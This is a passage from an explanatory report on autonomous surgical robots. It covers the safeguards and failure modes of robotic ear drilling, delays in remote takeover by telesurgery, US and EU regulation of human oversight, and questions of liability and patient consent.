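| Bern | 9 | 6 | Tunnel too close to the nerve (1) or ear canal (1); no scan (1) |
| Belgium, first 25 | 25 | 22 | Software could not confirm the position (2); tunnel too close to the nerve (1) |
| Belgium, all 33 | 33 | 28 | Software failure (2); no safe distance on the scan (1); warning from the nerve test (2) |

"Finished by the robot" refers only to the drilling. Surgeons still inserted the electrodes by hand. None of these patients had temporary or lasting damage to the facial nerve. That is encouraging, but 28 completed tunnels without an injury show only that the injury rate is probably below about 10 per cent. This isn't enough to establish that the robot is as safe as ordinary surgery.

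Some of the conversions were unnecessary in hindsight. In all three Bern patients, the surgeon looked through a microscope and confirmed that the tunnel was clear of the facial nerve. One of the Belgian scans that the software could not use showed a safe path when the team later opened it on another computer. These patients lost the possible benefits of a smaller opening, but it makes sense to convert whenever a check is missing if the fallback is an operation that surgeons do routinely, as it was here.

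In Bern, the scan and its analysis took 54 minutes on average, compared with 27 minutes for all the robotic drilling. This keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer, but the drill is out of the head during the scan, so it can't do any harm while the team decides what to do.

The 0.4-millimetre margin is based on tests on human cadavers, in which the drill was off by 0.15 millimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Abari and colleagues describe the margin as three standard deviations above that average error (0.15 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.39). The earlier robot was less accurate in the Bern patients, with an average error of 0.21 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.09, so it would have needed a margin of 0.48 millimetres by the same rule. Only errors towards the nerve are dangerous, so 0.4 may still be enough for most patients, but the calculation shows why the team also needed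 to check the tunnel during the operation.

### Do the safeguards share a blind spot?

Several safeguards can fail together if they all rely on the same wrong information. This nearly happened to one of Abari's patients. The scan taken during surgery showed a distance of 0.415 millimetres to the facial nerve, just above the minimum allowed, so the robot continued. After the third nerve test, the responses no longer indicated a safe distance, and the surgeon switched to conventional surgery. The team later found that part of the nerve had been outlined wrongly in the planning software and that the true distance was 0.29 millimetres.

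The wrong outline made the tunnel look safe even on the new scan. The nerve test did not use the outline. This is good evidence that a different kind of sensor can catch an error that repeating the first check would miss.

| Check | What it relies on | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | The first scan and the outline of the nerve | A wrong outline |
| Scan during surgery | A new scan and the outline of the nerve | A wrong outline; a shift after the scan |
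| Estimate from drilling force | Bone density on the first scan and the outline of the nerve | A wrong outline; bone too uniform to give a clear match |
| Nerve test | Response of the face muscles to a current | A nerve that responds only to a stronger current than expected |

The force estimate is not a fully independent check, because it compares the drilling forces with the same scan that the team used for the plan. It was also inaccurate in two of the eight Bern patients with both measurements, where it put the nerve about 0.8 millimetres further away than the new scan did, an error twice the size of the safety margin. In the other six, it agreed with the new scan to within about 0.1 millimetres.

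The nerve test also has weaknesses. Ansó, Dür and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective Validation of Facial Nerve Monitoring to Prevent Nerve Damage*, tried it in sheep with all the robot's other safeguards switched off. The surgeon did not know how close each path would come to the nerve and stopped only when the test gave a warning. None of these paths damaged the structure of the nerve. But the test had given no warning at three of the seven points where the drill had entered the nerve's bony canal. The researchers could not test whether the nerves still worked properly.

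Even an unreliable second check can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the scan misses 10 per cent of dangerous paths and the nerve test misses three in seven. If the two fail independently, about 4 per cent of dangerous paths will get past both. If whatever causes the scan to miss a path also causes the nerve test to miss it, the figure could remain at 10 per cent.

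The robot also needs separate sensors for different dangers. In Labadie's trial, a scan partway through the drilling confirmed that the drill was on course, and it passed the facial nerve without touching it, but the patient woke up with that side of his face paralysed. Surgeons found the nerve intact and covered by bone, and concluded that heat from the drill had injured it. In later bench tests, the bit briefly exceeded 93 °C. The patient had mostly recovered a year later. No measurement of position, however independent, would have prevented this injury. HEARO's short drilling steps and rinsing of the tunnel are meant to keep the bone cool.

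The nerve monitor had beeped once, very briefly, but the team attributed this to the taste nerve and continued. In Abari's series, too, the team went on drilling in one patient after the scan had shown only 0.222 millimetres to the nerve, well under the limit. They stopped when the nerve test then gave a clear warning. An independent safeguard can make up for such a decision, but only if people don't explain away its warning as well.

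No response can mean either that the nerve is safe or that the test isn't working. If the electrodes in the face have slipped, or the patient has had a muscle relaxant, there may be no response however close the drill comes to the nerve. Abari's team therefore stimulated the nerve directly to check the electrodes before relying on the test. Other automatic safeguards need similar checks, since a camera frozen on a good image also raises no alarm.

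Separate stop circuits deal with a computer that no longer responds. An emergency stop button can be connected directly to the motor power and the brakes, so that it works even if the control program has frozen. A watchdog can also stop the robot in that situation, without anyone pressing a button. It is a timer that triggers a stop unless the software resets it at regular intervals. The kidney-tumour robot's supervisor could end the control program, but that requires a computer that still works.

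A stop circuit doesn't detect whether the robot is in the right place. If the software is running normally with a wrong outline, it will keep resetting the watchdog while the drill approaches the nerve. The circuit can also select between stopping, holding and withdrawing only if designers build that choice into the hardware. A clamp, for example, could have jaws that lock when the power goes off.

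## Can a surgeon take over from a distance?

The hospitals where autonomous surgery would help most may have nobody on site who can finish the operation if the robot stops. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, says on its programme page *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* that 335,000 Americans a year have strokes that thrombectomy could treat, but only 12 per cent of them receive it. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that offers the procedure. ARPA-H wants robots to perform it at the patient's nearest hospital.

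A specialist in another city could supervise an autonomous surgical robot on a screen. Even a good connection would add some delay, but that would be a much smaller problem than having no surgeon beside the patient.

### Where the delay comes from

In telesurgery, a surgeon controls a robot in another building, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. A computer compresses the camera image, sends it over the network, unpacks it and displays it. The surgeon's command then has to travel back to the robot, which carries it out.

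*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured these delays in 18 operations over distances of 450 to 2,200 kilometres. On average, the network round trip took 38 milliseconds, video coding took 20 and the display took 21, about 80 in total. Only the network delay grew with distance, from 17 milliseconds on the shortest route to 53 on the longest. The total leaves out the time the robot's arm takes to respond.

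Satellite links are much slower than wired ones. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes Canadian experiments in which a signal's round trip took 64 milliseconds by wire and 580 by satellite.

### How much delay is too much?

Delay slows surgeons down well before it makes a task impossible. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people did four tasks with a surgical robot at delays of up to 300 milliseconds. They were slower at 70 milliseconds than with no delay. They were no slower at 100 than at 70, but their times rose steadily beyond that. At delays of up to 100 milliseconds, people with experience of robotic surgery did at least as well as people without that experience did with no delay.

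With a long delay, the surgeon sees the instrument where it was a moment ago and keeps moving it after it has reached the target. The surgeon then corrects, and may overshoot again. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review that found this back-and-forth movement at longer delays, and notes that there is still no agreed limit on delay.

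Proposed limits on communication delay vary widely. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, surgeons operated on pigs, and those in the supervising role tended to give lower ratings to delays of 150 milliseconds or more. A Brazilian programme described in *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* hands control to the bedside surgeon when the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds. In an older experiment, a surgeon in Baltimore who performed tasks remotely in Singapore considered any delay below 700 milliseconds acceptable.

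These limits measure different things. With a delay of 600 milliseconds, a surgeon may be able to finish a simple task by making a small movement and waiting to see the result, but this approach is poorly suited to catching a bleeding vessel.

### What delay adds to a takeover

The kidney-tumour robot's needle cuts at 2 millimetres per second. Suppose the supervising surgeon takes 1 second to notice a fault and send the stop command, and the arm travels another 0.15 millimetres while stopping. Even if the surgeon were in the same room, the needle would travel 2.15 millimetres in all. At the closest point in an average operation, the tumour was 2.17 millimetres away, so the needle would stop 0.02 millimetres from it.

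When the surgeon is far away, the image reaches them late and their stop command reaches the robot late. The table adds the delays from Tai's trial and from the Canadian satellite link. The last row assumes the connection drops for 2 seconds just as the surgeon sends the command.

| Connection | Added delay | Needle travels | With the planned 6 mm margin | With 2.17 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | None | 2.15 mm | Stops 3.85 mm short | Stops 0.02 mm short |
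| Land network | 0.08 s | 2.31 mm | Stops 3.69 mm short | Cuts 0.14 mm into the tumour |
| Satellite | 0.62 s | 3.39 mm | Stops 2.61 mm short | Cuts 1.22 mm into the tumour |
| Land network, drops for 2 s | 2.08 s | 6.31 mm | Cuts 0.31 mm into the tumour | Cuts 4.14 mm into the tumour |

A monitor in the operating room also has some delay, so the true difference between the first two rows is slightly smaller. Over a good land network, distance changes the outcome only when a surgeon in the room would barely have succeeded.

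A dropped connection is far more dangerous. A watchdog timer could protect against it by putting the robot in its safe state when a regular signal from the surgeon's console stops. If the robot expected that signal every tenth of a second, the needle would travel only about 0.35 millimetres after the connection dropped, including the stopping distance.

Delay also matters more if the surgeon has to steer the robot after stopping it, for example to sew a torn vessel, because every movement is then delayed, not just the stop command.

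### What the trials tested

The strongest evidence on telesurgery comes from a randomised trial in China, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour, and nine withdrew. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and the average network delay was between 20.1 and 47.5 milliseconds, depending on the route.

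All 32 remote operations and 30 of the 31 local ones succeeded. The team had to postpone the other local operation for three days because equipment had crushed one of the robot's cables. Blood loss and complications were similar in the two groups. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which patients were in which group. Some of the authors worked for the robot's maker.

The trial counted any switch from the remote surgeon to the local one as a failure. All 32 operations succeeded, so we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 9 per cent of such operations would fail. But because no switch occurred, the trial provides no evidence on how well a takeover would have gone.

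*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports a takeover during one of five operations in São Paulo, in which the surgeon was about 5 kilometres from the patient. Near the end of the first operation, a prostate removal, a cable came loose on the patient's side and the remote surgeon lost control of the robot. The surgeon at the bedside took over and completed the remaining ten minutes or so without complications. In another operation the power failed briefly, but a backup supply kept the robot running.

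The network was working when the São Paulo cable came loose, and the delay was only about 12 milliseconds. A faster or more reliable long-distance connection would not have prevented that failure or the one in China.

### Who was beside the patient?

In the Chinese trial, a local surgeon had a second console in the operating room and could take control of the same robot. In São Paulo, the team accepted patients only if a bedside surgeon could finish the operation alone.

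Other recent remote operations also had a surgeon on site as backup. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes operations on patients in Kuwait by a surgeon in Shanghai. The local surgeon had the same specialist qualifications as the remote one. During a 2025 meeting of ERUS, a European society for robotic urology, a surgeon in London removed the prostate of a patient in Aalst, Belgium, while another surgeon stood by in the operating theatre. In *The Realization of a Remote Robotic Breast Surgery*, a breast surgeon was at the patient's side, already in sterile clothing, with instruments for open surgery in the room.

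These operations show that a surgeon can operate from far away while another surgeon waits next to the patient, but not that the second surgeon is unnecessary. Showing that would be a much larger step. A hospital that could keep a surgeon next to the patient might not need the robot to be autonomous.

*Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese guidelines, distinguishes three arrangements. In telementoring, the remote surgeon only gives advice, by speaking or by drawing on the local surgeon's screen. In telesurgical support, the remote surgeon also operates the robot, but the local team must be able to finish the operation without help. In full telesurgery, no surgeon is on site, and other local staff must handle emergencies. Japan does not currently allow full telesurgery.

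The table divides the work of a takeover between the remote specialist and the people in the room.

| Task | Remote specialist | People in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a plan | Yes | Only if qualified |
| Stop the robot | Yes, while the connection works | Yes |
| Steer the robot after a software fault | Yes, if the arms and connection still work | Yes, with a second console and training |
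| Advise on a rescue | Yes | Carry out the advice |
| Change an instrument or free a stuck one | No | Yes |
| Detach the robot, open the patient and press on a vessel | No | Yes, if trained |

Mori and colleagues require a separate line for sound and pictures of the operating room, so the remote surgeon can still give advice if the robot's connection fails. They also recommend letting the remote surgeon see the patient's heart rhythm and blood pressure, which could reveal problems that the surgical camera doesn't show.

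Advice helps only if someone can act on it in time. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a teleoperated robot stalled for 3.7 minutes during a gallbladder operation on a pig, and the team had to restart its software. A human patient bleeding at half a litre a minute would have lost almost 2 litres in that time unless someone at the bedside had controlled the bleeding.

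### The humanoid robots in San Diego

The humanoid robots that operated on two pigs in a study published in July 2026 also needed a lot of help at the bedside. Their developers hope to use them where surgeons are scarce. One of the surgeons told ABC News that he could imagine such a robot on a ship or in a village.

Some coverage made autonomous surgery sound closer than it is. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* says that in one of the operations, two humanoids "finished the operation solo". UC San Diego's own press release, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, credits that operation to a "robot-robot team".

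The paper itself, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, instead reports that a senior surgeon controlled the operating robot in both procedures. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue in the first operation, but a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both. That assistant was another senior surgeon or a surgeon in advanced training.

People also made the openings for the instruments. They clipped the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. During the second operation, some bile spilled and the liver bled slightly. The team controlled both with suction and electric current.

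The team recalibrated or repositioned the robot 12 times, eight in the first operation and four in the second. Some of these adjustments were needed because the animal's breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base had moved the instruments relative to their ports. A remote surgeon could notice such a shift on the screen, but somebody in the room would have to move the robot.

The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* correctly reported that humans drove every movement from a nearby console. Even at that short distance, the tool lagged the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds. Adding the 47.5-millisecond round trip on the longest route in the Chinese trial would bring the total to about 200 milliseconds.

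A surgeon who took over through this robot would also have worse control than with an ordinary surgical robot. In a bench test, 13 surgeons moving pegs between posts averaged 560 seconds and 6.25 errors with the humanoid, compared with 118 seconds and 1.33 errors with a da Vinci. But they did better with the humanoid than with hand-held instruments, so it could still be useful as an assistant.

### Treating a stroke without a specialist nearby

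ARPA-H's programme aims to remove the specialist from the room. In its announcement of the funded teams, the agency commits up to $175.3 million over five years. Four teams are developing robots to reach the brain through the blood vessels, and a fifth is building a simulator to test them. Two others are working on tiny robots that move through the body, including one that removes clots. None of the programme's milestones involves a living patient. The teams must demonstrate autonomous functions on a bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and whole procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months.

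The programme aims to produce a robot that works "without direct human input". MedTech Dive reports that Siemens Healthineers, which leads one of the teams, wants to use such a robot to treat strokes over long distances. But neither the announcement nor the programme page explains what a hospital should do if a robot fails partway through a procedure.

Such a hospital would need some skilled staff even if nothing went wrong. UCLA Health describes a remote thrombectomy in Canada in which a physician on site had to puncture the artery. Even if a robot could do that too, someone would still have to look after the patient and respond to a fault.

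Some failures would mainly delay treatment. ARPA-H estimates that every 10 minutes of delay in treating a stroke adds 39 days of disability. Suppose a patient is an hour from a specialist centre, and a robot at the local hospital could remove the clot as quickly as a specialist. If the robot succeeds, the patient is treated an hour sooner and avoids about 234 days of disability. If it tries for an hour and fails without doing any damage, the patient still has to travel and is treated an hour later than if they had gone straight to the centre, which adds about 234 days. On average, patients would benefit only if the robot succeeded more than half the time.

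If the team gave up after 20 minutes, a failure would cost only 78 days. The robot would then need to succeed just over a quarter of the time, because:

234p > 78(1 − p) when p > 0.25

A failure plan would benefit from a time limit for abandoning the attempt, with an ambulance already waiting. Patients who couldn't have reached a specialist anyway would lose less from an attempt that failed without harming them.

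If the robot tears an artery in the brain, the bleeding could become dangerous long before the patient reaches a specialist an hour away. A remote doctor might be able to steer the catheter and block the leak, but only if the robot still works. Otherwise, the local staff would have to control the bleeding.

ARPA-H's teams could test this by staging faults during operations on animals, with the specialist in another building and only an ordinary local hospital's staff in the room. According to BMJ Group's *Telesurgery as reliable as standard robotic surgery for some urological procedures*, UK researchers found the public willing to take part in trials but saying "not yet" to fully autonomous surgery. Before agreeing to such an operation, a patient could reasonably ask who in the building could stop any bleeding.

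## What do the rules require of the supervising surgeon, and who is liable?

Most rules on surgical robots apply to the manufacturer, which must show that its robot is safe enough to sell. In Europe, manufacturers will also have to build AI-controlled robots so that a person can oversee them. The surgeon's duties come mainly from negligence law, under which a surgeon who harms a patient by failing to take reasonable care may have to pay compensation.

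### How the FDA clears a surgical robot

The FDA decides whether a robot can go on sale and for which uses. It generally does not regulate how doctors practise, so it does not tell surgeons how closely to watch. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, sets out the main routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance** is for a moderate-risk device. The manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.
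- **De Novo classification** is for a moderate-risk device with no such predecessor.
- **Premarket approval** is for a high-risk device. The manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

The FDA clears each robot for stated uses. In December 2025, it added a type of mastectomy (breast removal) to the da Vinci SP's cleared uses through the 510(k) route. AJRC (2026) petitioned the agency to remove that use and to review how it had reached the decision. This robot is teleoperated, so the dispute is about evidence, not autonomy. But the FDA has also cleared more autonomous robots as moderate-risk devices, including the three at level 3.

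Agler, a deputy office director at the FDA, said in an August 2026 talk that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval, the stricter route, once it has autonomous functions. She warned in her slides that a machine may carry out an error "before the user can interrupt or override the system". She also listed over-reliance on the machine and loss of awareness of the patient's condition as risks. Manufacturers can reduce these risks by studying how people use the robot and by testing it on the bench, in animals and in patients.

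A talk is not binding, and formal guidance is lagging. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on robotic surgery only as "under construction". It puts the final version of the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in devices on the lower-priority of its two main lists.

In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It proposes grading risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether software that takes several steps on its own, with fewer chances for human review, needs extra oversight.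 SAGES, an American surgical society, complained in a 2025 white paper that the device classes were designed for tools with fixed functions.

None of this gives a minimum time that a supervisor must have to respond.

### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies to surgical robots, makes manufacturers reduce risks in a set order. They must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protection such as automatic stops and alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a fault for the surgeon to catch if it could reasonably have designed the fault out.

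The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI. This includes AI in a medical device if its failure could endanger the patient and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the Act, gives the wording. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, and the measures must match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

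- understand the system's limits and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- intervene or stop it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These duties fall on the manufacturer. The hospital must then assign oversight to someone suitable. The Act's introductory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that overseers need "the necessary competence, training and authority". It also calls for built-in limits that the system can't override and for guidance on when and how to intervene.

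These duties may not apply to some autonomous robots. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to act, and its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would cover a robot that learned from demonstrations, like SRT-H, but might not cover one that mills bone along a fixed path.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 14 does not apply to surgical robots yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the date for medical devices at 2 August 2028, one year later than the original Act's date for AI in regulated products. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes this as a postponement from 2 August 2026, but that was the Act's general starting date. The original date for regulated products was 2 August 2027.

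The Omnibus left medical devices in the group of products to which the Act's detailed requirements apply directly. The European Parliament had wanted to remove medical devices and other products from that group, but the final text removed only machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reaches the same conclusion.

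Industry wanted the exemption, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) objects that device companies still have overlapping duties under two laws. But *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess medical devices, notes that the exemption would have moved the requirements into device law, and that manufacturers can have their compliance with both laws checked in one assessment.

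The rules could still change in two ways. First, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that the Commission can limit the matching parts of the AI Act. These could include Article 14 on human oversight, although the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent article. Second, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into the same group as machinery, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

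A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a robot model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that never had to comply with Article 14.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine what counts as high-risk. Software meant only for convenience or automation no longer counts as having a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger someone, so a manufacturer could not avoid the Act by claiming that software that steers a scalpel is only for convenience.

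### What the technical standards say about stopping

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show that they have met legal requirements. IEC 60601-4-1, which covers degrees of autonomy in medical equipment, offers guidance but sets no pass/fail criteria. It recommends that manufacturers consider separately how far a machine monitors the situation, generates options, selects one and carries it out, and that they take this into account when they assess risks and design the controls.

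IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotic surgical equipment. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, which has rules on all three parts of a mechanical failure:

- **Stopping.** An emergency stop must work with a single action and must not create a new danger. The manufacturer can rely on it only if the operator is close enough and can respond quickly enough to prevent harm.
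- **Single faults.** The equipment must remain acceptably safe if one protective measure fails or one abnormal condition arises.
- **Releasing the patient.** It must be possible to free the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. With a keyhole robot, this includes getting the instruments out and the arms away.

"Quickly" has no numerical definition here. Also, a robot that can withstand the failure of any one part can still cut in the wrong place, as HEARO could have done when someone outlined a patient's facial nerve incorrectly.

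### Is a stop button enough if there is no time to press it?

Suppose an autonomous robot is injecting a drug under the retina, and its needle doesn't stop at the right depth. The surgeon has a stop button but only 0.21 seconds before the needle does permanent damage, too little time for anyone to react. If the manufacturer offers the button as its only protection against this fault, the rules would probably apply as follows.

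| Rule | Is the button enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Depends on the evidence | There is no fixed response time, but the manufacturer should reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Medical Device Regulation | No, if better protection is feasible | Safe design and automatic protection come before reliance on the user |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not | Oversight has to be effective, and the robot has to halt in a safe state |
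| IEC 60601-1 | No | The operator can't respond in time to prevent harm |

Article 14 is the hardest to interpret. A manufacturer could argue that its robot has the stop button the article requires, and that "appropriate and proportionate" means it need not do more. But oversight that can't affect the outcome is hard to call effective, and pressing the button would leave the needle in a moving eye, which is not a safe state. No court has ruled on this for a surgical robot, since the duty does not yet apply.

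Article 14 allows manufacturers to build protection into the system, so reading it as requiring time for a human to correct every fault would be just as unreasonable. That reading would rule out systems like the tracker in laser eye surgery, which protects patients because it reacts faster than people can. The injection robot could comply if the surgeon approved the target, an independent circuit withdrew the needle automatically, and the surgeon dealt with slower faults. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the circuit works, because the surgeon could not compensate if it failed.

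*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction, using the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners in that debate argued that merely pressing a button each time a light comes on should not count as control. By the paper's definition, a surgeon who approves the robot's actions without enough time or information to judge them is not in meaningful control.

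How much control a surgeon needs also depends on the tissue. Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC and STAR at the same level of autonomy, but they expect STAR to need closer supervision because it works on soft tissue. They also note that one reason to automate microsurgery is to let less experienced surgeons offer it, but perhaps only the most experienced could supervise it properly.

They would allow some exceptions to human control. If an artery in the brain bursts, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. They suggest a new level of autonomy, between levels 3 and 4, at which a robot could carry out a limited emergency task without permission. This would at least be more honest than giving the surgeon only a fifth of a second to veto the robot's plan.

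### Who may have to pay

With an ordinary surgical robot, lawyers first ask whether the machine malfunctioned. If it did, the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. Otherwise, they consider whether the surgeon is liable (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022, *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*). Liability is harder to assign when the robot is autonomous, because the robot may make the harmful movement after the surgeon has selected the task, or the surgeon may make it while following a path the robot has chosen.

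| Who | Possible grounds for liability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Careless choice of patient, approval, supervision or repair; poor consent | Approves a path that visibly runs through a nerve |
| Hospital | Mistakes by its staff; poor training, staffing or maintenance | Nobody in the room can detach the robot |
| Manufacturer | Faulty design or production; inadequate warnings | The needle fails to halt and nothing else stops it |

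More than one party may be liable for the same injury. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove a patient's prostate, his first time doing so without an experienced colleague overseeing him. After complications, the team switched to open surgery. The Washington Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the manufacturer had a duty to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot. It ordered a new trial because the jury had not been told about the duty to warn the hospital.

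In the United States, stricter FDA approval can make it harder to sue a device's manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. Devices cleared through the less strict 510(k) route generally lack that protection. If a robot's autonomy means it needs premarket approval, an injured patient may have fewer claims against the company and more reason to pursue the surgeon and the hospital.

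Europe is moving in the other direction. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Patients will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a surgeon's mistake contributed to the harm, but it may be able to recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital afterwards.

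### Could the surgeon take the blame for the machine?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over the system. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

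One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they lost control. They made serious errors, but she argues that the focus on those errors drew attention away from how automation had shaped their role and skills.

A supervising surgeon could easily end up in that position. The hospital's records would show who was supervising, which plan was approved and that nobody pressed the stop button. If the robot's log showed an alarm 0.3 seconds before the injury, the surgeon might look inattentive to anyone who did not know how long people take to react. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, point out that surgeons oversee more as they operate less. They warn against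 placing a disproportionate share of responsibility on any one party.

Courts do not have to follow the pattern Elish warns about. Under product liability law, patients can sue the manufacturer, which usually has more money than the surgeon. The surgeon may be more exposed outside the courtroom, because only the surgeon has a medical licence and a personal reputation to lose.

There is also a good case for naming one responsible clinician. A surgeon who must answer for the result has a strong reason to turn down an unsuitable patient, question a doubtful plan and make sure the hand instruments are ready. In an emergency, the team knows who decides, and afterwards the patient has someone who must explain what happened. Without such a person, the hospital, the manufacturer and its software suppliers could blame one another.

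This is a convincing argument for giving surgeons duties they can carry out, but it does not justify blaming them for a fault that nobody could have stopped. Ficuciello and colleagues would hold responsible only a surgeon who neglected a duty of control, and only if more careful work might have prevented the harm. The surgeon in the eye example would not be to blame for failing to press the button within 0.21 seconds, but could be to blame for using the robot after learning that its needle sometimes failed to halt.

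The manufacturer's instructions will influence how courts judge the surgeon. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the overseer followed them is likely to matter. That is fair if the instructions are realistic. But an instruction to "monitor the robot at all times and intervene immediately" would shift blame to the surgeon without making anyone safer, so a court should also ask whether a trained surgeon could have followed it.

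### Sharing responsibility in advance

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues suggest settling some of these questions before the operation. Their "Robo-Terms" would work like Incoterms, the standard trade terms that fix when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. They also propose an impact assessment covering who does what, whether staff are trained enough, how likely a failure is and how likely someone is to detect it. A standard system for reporting incidents would show whether those estimates were right.

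For a takeover, the most important term would be when responsibility passes to the surgeon. It would be fairer to set this at the point when the surgeon has had a realistic time to respond and has working control of the instruments, rather than when the alarm sounds, as a manufacturer might prefer. The manufacturer would be responsible for the robot's behaviour until then, and the surgeon for their own actions afterwards. The robot would need to record its images, alarms and commands so that both sides could establish when control had passed.

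Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also want clear guidance for each level of autonomy. They put the da Vinci at level 2, while other researchers put it at 0 or 1, and such guidance would be difficult to provide until the levels are settled. Guidance based on specific tasks, such as approving the plan or stopping the needle, would be easier to apply.

Such a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer can't take away the rights of a patient who didn't sign it. Some injuries may involve neither a careless surgeon nor a provable defect. A scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault, would help patients in these cases, but it would do less to establish who should fix the robot.

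### What patients should know before they agree

Surgeons can be liable for poor consent even if the operation goes well technically. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues say poor consent can include failing to disclose the robot's risks or the surgeon's own level of skill with it. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's 2015 *Montgomery* ruling requires doctors to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A surgeon's inability to finish the operation by hand could well be such a risk.

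Ficuciello and colleagues want patients to know what powers the surgeon has to override the robot, and how its results compare with those of ordinary surgery. They suggest bringing in an engineer if the surgeon can't answer a patient's technical questions. To understand the limits of a takeover, a patient would also need answers to more specific questions:

- Who will supervise the robot, and will that person be in the room?
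- During which steps could a fault cause harm before anyone could stop it, and what protects me then?
- How often has the robot failed to finish this operation, and what happened to those patients?
- If it stops halfway, can you finish by hand, and how many of these operations have you done by hand in the past year?

For many of the operations in which a robot would be most useful, it would be misleading to say that the surgeon can take over at any time. A surgeon planning an autonomous injection into a retinal vein could instead say, "I can stop the robot at any point, but while the needle is inside the vein, stopping may not prevent damage, and I probably couldn't finish the injection by hand."

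For a new robot, nobody will know the answers to some of these questions yet. Patients who are told this can still agree to the operation. Their consent would cover the risks disclosed to them, but it would not excuse a surgeon's carelessness or a defect in the robot.
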